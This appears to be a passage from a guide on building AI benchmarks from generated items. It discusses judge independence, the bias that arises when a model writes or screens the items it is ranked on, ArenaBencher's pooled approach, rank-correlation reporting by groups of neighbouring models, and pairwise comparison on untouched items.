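Any judge used to grade answers should come from outside the group of models being ranked. CHASE-QA ranked GPT-4o while also using it as author and judge. When every strong judge is also being ranked, a builder can use a panel of models and have people check the results. MathArena did this for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad: a jury of models graded the proofs, and a person then reviewed all of them.

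For the failure screen, Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the screening model to measure difficulty. A builder should leave the screening models and their close relatives out of the ranking, or at least mark their scores. *ArenaBencher* (2025) instead spreads the penalty across a pool of six models. It makes existing questions harder using the answers of three models drawn at random from the pool, with each model taking part equally often, and then measures whether the scores fell evenly. This helps with comparisons inside the pool, but a model outside it would still have an advantage.

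Reporting agreement separately for the strongest models would show whether a generated benchmark can rank them. Perlitz and colleagues suggest giving the correlation for groups of 5, 10 and 20 models with neighbouring ranks, as well as for the whole range.

A builder who records which model wrote and screened each item can also compare any two models using only the items that neither of them touched. If seven models each wrote a seventh of a 500-item test, with no screening, about 357 items remain for any pair of them. The standard error is about 18% larger than on the full test, a fairly small increase for a neutral comparison. The method fails when the same leading model had to write or screen every item, which is most likely for the hardest questions.
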